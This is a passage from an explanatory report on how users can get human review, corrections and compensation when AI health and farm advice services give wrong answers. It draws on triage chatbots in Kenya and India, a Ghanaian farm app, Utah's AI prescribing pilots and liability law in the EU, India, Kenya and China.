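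## Recourse when advice is wrong: human review, complaints and compensation

A user who doubts advice can ask someone else before she acts. If she has already acted, she may need a correction or emergency help, and if she has lost a crop or her health has suffered, she may want compensation. Earlier recourse is usually worth more. A second opinion could have saved Wu's sesame, whereas compensation could only have replaced some of the money. But a second opinion helps only if the user suspects a problem or the service flags one, and neither happened in Wu's case.

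### How the PROMPTS helpdesk sorts questions

PROMPTS, the Kenyan text-message service whose trial found small improvements in what women knew and did, automatically checks messages for that suspicion. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that assigns each incoming message a topic and a priority. The software answers about 86% of messages and passes the rest to trained clinical staff, who work around the clock and reply to high-priority cases within a minute.

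In *Faith's Story*, Jacaranda Health, the non-profit that runs PROMPTS, describes automating night-time replies even to urgent messages, so people may not always have answered them. Faith Asayo messaged PROMPTS that she was bleeding early in pregnancy, and within minutes got an automatic reply that this was a warning sign. A transport company then took her to hospital. For a woman hours from a clinic, the transport may matter more than whether a person wrote the reply.

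Nurses also follow up. Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa* describes two women whom PROMPTS advised to go to hospital. Nurses phoned both afterwards to make sure they had got treatment. A call like this can identify a woman who believed the advice but couldn't pay for the journey.

According to Hamilton, the software classifies the type and urgency of a question with 90% to 93% accuracy. At 12,000 questions a day, that is 840 to 1,200 mistakes a day. Many are probably harmless, such as filing a question about diet under the wrong topic, but the accuracy figure doesn't separate these from missed emergencies.

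IDRC's *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence* includes a success story that may contain a missed warning. Veronica Kavindu had headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps in her last trimester. PROMPTS advised her to drink more water, raise her legs and visit a health centre if she started bleeding. Headaches and swelling late in pregnancy can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that raises blood pressure, so sending her for a blood-pressure check straight away would have been safer. If the software classified her message as routine, no nurse would have seen it in time to recommend the check.

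### The nurses' workload

Hamilton gives a higher share of escalated questions than Vatsa and colleagues do, at 30%, and says that about a dozen nurses handle them. If each nurse works five eight-hour shifts a week, that is 8.6 shifts a day, or about three nurses on duty at any time. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS* reports that the service now gets more than 15,000 questions a day. The table shows how long a dozen nurses could spend on each escalated question, and how many nurses the service would need to spend five minutes on each:

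| Questions a day | Share escalated | Escalated questions a day | Time for each with 12 nurses | Nurses needed for five minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,000 | 14% | 1,680 | 2.4 minutes | 25 |
| 12,000 | 30% | 3,600 | 1.1 minutes | 53 |
| 15,000 | 30% | 4,500 | 55 seconds | 66 |

Jacaranda may have hired more nurses as the service grew. A dozen nurses could still answer the most urgent questions within a minute by taking those first, but the other escalated questions would get a very short reply or a long wait. Escalating fewer questions would reduce the nurses' workload, but the service would then miss more of the serious ones.

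### How many emergencies the software misses

MATRI, a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India, avoids the staffing problem because no person handles its escalations. It sends the woman a message that experts wrote in advance, telling her to seek care that day or immediately. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested it on 150 invented cases, each in English, Hindi and Assamese. It failed to escalate 31 of the 270 messages that called for care (11.5%) and escalated 24 of the 180 that didn't (13.3%). It caught 97% of emergencies but only 80% of problems that needed care the same day.

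A second check triggered 160 of the 263 escalations. In these cases, the language model had already drafted an ordinary answer, and the software then checked the draft for signs of danger.

MATRI responded with a prepared text to 17 of 781 messages from real users. Experts also reviewed those 17 messages and agreed with the decision in 15 cases. But because this review covered only messages that the software had picked out, it can't reveal any emergencies the software missed.

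Noora Health, an Indian non-profit, runs a service that gets more than 50,000 questions a month. Nurses answer every medical question, and software finds the ones that can't wait. If the software misses an emergency, a nurse still reads the message, but later. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software was rebuilt after the first version caught only 57% of emergencies in tests. In the new version, a language model picks out the symptoms, and fixed rules written by clinicians decide whether they amount to an emergency. It caught 119 of 147 emergencies, or 81%.

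The rules make mistakes easier to trace. In one test, a pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly identified this as severe high blood pressure, but the rule applied only to women registered as high-risk, and she wasn't. A clinician can widen a rule like that without retraining the model. Since the new version launched in June 2026, clinicians have added 48 rules.

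Even people may not be able to sort messages perfectly. Two clinicians independently labelled the 769 messages that Noora used to develop and test the system, and they agreed on 83% of them.

### When the expert answers too late

Passing a question to an expert helps only if the expert replies. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan, India, that forwarded questions it couldn't answer to a group of 15 nurse-midwives. Once three had replied and agreed, it sent the worker their joint answer.

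Over 107 days the chatbot forwarded 264 questions. It prompted the nurse-midwives 6,915 times, and they agreed to answer 1,491 times. Each question got an average of 2.3 replies, so they reached agreement on only 19. The joint answers took 59 hours on average. By then, the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere and often overlooked the one from the chatbot.

One full-time nurse could have handled all the questions, but the nurse-midwives already had full-time jobs, weren't paid for answering, and sent no replies after five in the evening. Requiring three of them to agree also delayed or blocked answers that one could have given. Even without that rule, the service would have been too slow for a sick child, because individual replies took 31 hours on average.

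The ASHABot chatbot escalated questions only when it detected that it could not answer them. One health worker who had mixed up the vaccines for two babies asked it about the mistake, and it told her that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She was relieved, and said that otherwise she would have gone back to the children's homes repeatedly to check on them. The answer may have been right, but it replaced those visits. Her supervisor would not have learned of the mix-up from the chatbot either, because the researchers kept the conversations private so that workers would ask questions freely.

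### What a reviewer adds by agreeing

Pezego, a farm app in Ghana, is designed so that extension officers check new AI drafts before farmers get them. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Pezego-HITL* that officers reviewed 135 drafts during training sessions and substantively changed 19 (14%). In 16 of the 19, the officers changed the choice of pesticide or the dose, where errors are most likely to hurt a farmer.

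Li and colleagues count the other 116 drafts as correct because officers accepted them. But an officer may accept a wrong draft because she is in a hurry or it reads well. Even the physicians described earlier, who had far more training in their subject, became more likely to misjudge a skin condition when a model was wrong about it.

Noora's figures raise a similar doubt, because nurses may be accepting emergency flags that a clinician with more time would reject. In the test, clinicians judged 38% of the software's flags to be false alarms, but nurses using the service marked only 17.8% as false. The test messages may also have been harder, since the software flagged about 45% of them, compared with 18.7% of messages in daily use. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses under time pressure make mistakes, and plan to check their decisions.

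A reviewer who usually agrees can make wrong advice more harmful, because farmers trust advice more when an expert has approved it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and that farmers follow half of unchecked advice but 80% of advice marked as checked:

| Review | Wrong advice that farmers follow | Right advice that farmers follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 450 |
| Reviewer corrects 20 of the 100 errors | 64 | 736 |
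| Reviewer corrects 80 of the 100 errors | 16 | 784 |

The lax reviewer causes farmers to follow 14 more pieces of wrong advice, but also 286 more pieces of right advice. This does more good than harm overall unless a wrong answer does more than about 20 times as much harm as a right one does good. Wrong advice on spacing maize probably isn't that harmful, but wrong advice on herbicides might be. The reviewer would have to catch more than 37.5% of the errors to reduce the number of farmers following wrong advice.

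An operator can test its reviewers by slipping drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch. It could also ask reviewers to write down their own recommendation for some cases before they see the draft. Neither Pezego nor Noora has reported doing either.

The evidence that farmers benefit from Pezego's checks is weak. Li and colleagues surveyed 36 farmers who had used the app around training and demonstration sessions. Most said that an officer's check increased their trust and that the app had saved much of their crop. The survey had no comparison group, and farmers who had just met the project's staff may have given favorable answers out of politeness.

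Officers also have little time, as each supports an average of 1,481 farmers. If every farmer asked one question a month and each answer took five minutes to check, an officer would spend about four hours a day checking. Pezego reduces this work by reusing approved answers when the crop, pest and growth stage match, which covered 60% of questions in a simulation. But if an officer approves a wrong dose, Pezego may repeat it to every later farmer with the same problem.

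### Utah's staged review

The US state of Utah reduces physician review of AI prescribing in stages as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after they are made. After that, they check a weekly sample.

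By the rule of three, finding no serious mistakes in 100 patients would rule out only rates above about 3%, and finding none in 500 would rule out rates above 0.6%. That much evidence is reasonable for acne cream but far too little for a drug that can kill. Review after the fact also protects a patient less, because she may already have used the cream when the physician finds the mistake.

Weekly samples find common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. Suppose physicians check 10% of prescriptions. If the AI makes 20 serious mistakes a week, the first sample has an 88% chance of including at least one. If it makes one a week, physicians will take ten weeks on average to come across one.

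An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, it covers 192 drugs, and physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go out. But according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a sample of about 10%. If they checked only 250 patients in total, that would average little more than one per drug.

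In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the renewal pilot, but the state refused. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the reply from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, points out that a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer to the board for the first stage but not for the later ones. The reply also describes a simple form of recourse available at every stage, in which patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician to review the case.

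### Correcting a message after people have received it

A drug company can recall a bad batch because each pack carries a batch number, but there appears to be no published account of a farm or health service tracing everyone who received wrong advice and warning them.

People who received a broadcast are fairly easy to trace because the operator has a list of the numbers it called. Suppose a wrong message went to 500,000 farmers and 10,000 of them plan to follow it. If 80% still have the same number, 60% of those answer the call, and half of those have not yet acted, a correction would reach 2,400 of the 10,000 in time. Speed matters most here, because a correction sent the next day might arrive when almost none of them had acted.

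A chatbot's operator would first have to find the conversations that contain the mistake, which may be worded differently each time. This would be easier if the operator recorded which document and model version produced each answer. If a pesticide guide turned out to have the wrong dose, the operator could then look up every answer that drew on it. Pezego's library of approved answers could work in the same way.

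The operator also has to learn of the mistake. PROMPTS has an anonymous feedback channel, but IPA describes it as a way for women to report on the care they received. Buttons for rating whether an answer was helpful are a poor substitute for complaints. ASHABot's users chose "yes" 95.7% of the time, but people can find a wrong answer helpful. A better complaints system would let users report what they did and what happened next, and have an expert look for other people who received the same advice.

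### What the law allows users to claim

Europe is about to make it easier to claim compensation for some kinds of harm. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The new directive covers products marketed from that date, while older ones stay under the 1985 directive, according to 24hour-AR's *EU Product Liability Directive (EU PLD)*.

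Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) explains that software now counts as a product, including AI systems sold on their own. Most other digital data does not. The directive could therefore cover a wrong dose given by a chatbot but may not cover the same dose given in a recorded message.

Courts will have to decide whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective. A 2021 case under the old directive concerned an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, injuring one of them. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the paper it was printed on. An operator could argue the same about a chatbot, though the comparison is weaker when the software's purpose is to produce answers.

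The directive also covers only some losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property that the owner uses privately, such as a vegetable garden | Yes |
| Damage to property with both private and professional uses | Yes |
| Damage to a crop grown only for sale | No |
| Destroyed or corrupted data that the owner doesn't use for work | Yes |
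| Money lost without any injury or damage | No |

Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) confirms that the directive covers mixed uses, which might help a family that eats part of its harvest. A commercial farmer in Wu's position would have to rely on national law.

The best-known ruling on chatbot advice concerns the kind of loss in the last row. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket to a family funeral and apply for a reduced fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650 in damages. It rejected the airline's arguments that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that Moffatt should have checked the answer against another page of the airline's website.

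Moffatt had a screenshot, a receipt and a published price to compare it with. A farmer with a poor harvest has nothing as clear, and her rights depend on where she lives:

- In India, consumer law generally excludes free services, so a farmer would struggle to claim for a free government message. She would have a better case against a company that charged her. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that farmers who bought defective seed could claim as consumers, and that they didn't have to have kept some of the seed for testing.
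- Kenya's constitution gives consumers a right to compensation for loss from defective services, including public ones. It is unclear how a court would apply this to a wrong text message, but the country has small-claims courts that could hear a modest case.
- In China, consumer law extends to farmers who buy supplies for their own production. But in a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated a chatbot as a service and not a product, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault, and he lost. A farmer like Wu might argue that the company was careless not to check herbicides against the public pesticide register.

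### Why most losses would go uncompensated

A farmer who can prove that the advice was wrong may still be unable to prove that it caused her loss. For the rice farmer described at the start, a wrong dose raises the chance of a poor harvest from 30% to 40%. Of every 40 poor harvests among farmers who used the wrong dose, about 30 would have happened anyway. The chance that the advice caused hers is therefore about 25%, and civil courts generally require more than 50%. On statistics alone, she could win only if the wrong advice had more than doubled the risk.

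If 1,000 farmers used that dose, about 400 would have poor harvests, and the advice would have caused about 100 of them. Each of the 400 farmers would lose in court, so the operator would pay nothing for the poor harvests that the advice caused.

The EU directive makes proof easier in some cases. Courts can presume that a product was defective or that it caused the damage, and can order a company to disclose evidence, according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025). Disclosure would have helped in the bromide case, where the doctors never saw the conversation. It can't help if the company has deleted its records, or if nobody recorded how much fertiliser the farmer used.

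Disclaimers limit compensation less than they appear to. The law firm Reed Smith notes that companies can't use a contract to escape liability under the directive. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Utah's acne pilot, goes further. It forbids Nolla's terms of service from limiting the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and requires Nolla to submit those terms for review before launch. Elsewhere, a notice like the one Wu overlooked might still reduce what a court awards.

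For small losses, cost is a bigger problem. If a farmer has lost $100 and has a one-in-four chance of winning, her claim is worth $25 on average. Two days' lost wages and the bus fare to court could easily exceed that. Group claims spread the cost, but someone has to find the other farmers, and only the operator has a list of them.

### Compensation without proof of fault

An operator could instead promise to pay whenever its advice was wrong and the user lost money. In the example above, it could pay each of the 400 farmers a quarter of her loss. Some would get money for a bad season the advice didn't cause, and others would get too little, but the total would about equal the damage the advice had done. The United States does something similar for vaccines, where a small tax on each dose funds compensation for certain injuries without anyone having to prove negligence.

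The usual objection to guarantees is that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. The maize farmer with savings, who stood to gain $200 or lose $600, had an action threshold of 75%. If a guarantee covers 80% of her loss, she loses only $120, and her threshold falls to 37.5%. With full cover it falls to zero, and she has no financial reason to try the advice on a corner of the field first. A lower threshold is partly a benefit when the advice is good, because poor farmers could afford to follow it. For risky advice, such as a new mixture of herbicides, the guarantee could pay only farmers who had tested it on a small area.

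An operator that pays compensation out of its own budget has a stronger reason to check its messages. Compensation from a state fund, or from an insurer that charges every service the same premium, would remove that reason. Liability had benefits in the laboratory market described earlier, which gives some support for making the operator pay at least part of the compensation.

But a cheap service could not pay for all of these losses. Krishi Samruddhi, in Odisha, costs about $0.15 per farmer per year, or roughly $1 million for 7 million farmers. If one wrong message led 2% of them to lose $50 each, full compensation would cost $7 million. The operator might stop giving advice on doses and pesticides, and many farmers would go back to asking the dealer. Capping the operator's yearly payments and having the state pay the rest would keep the service running and still give the operator a reason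 to be careful.
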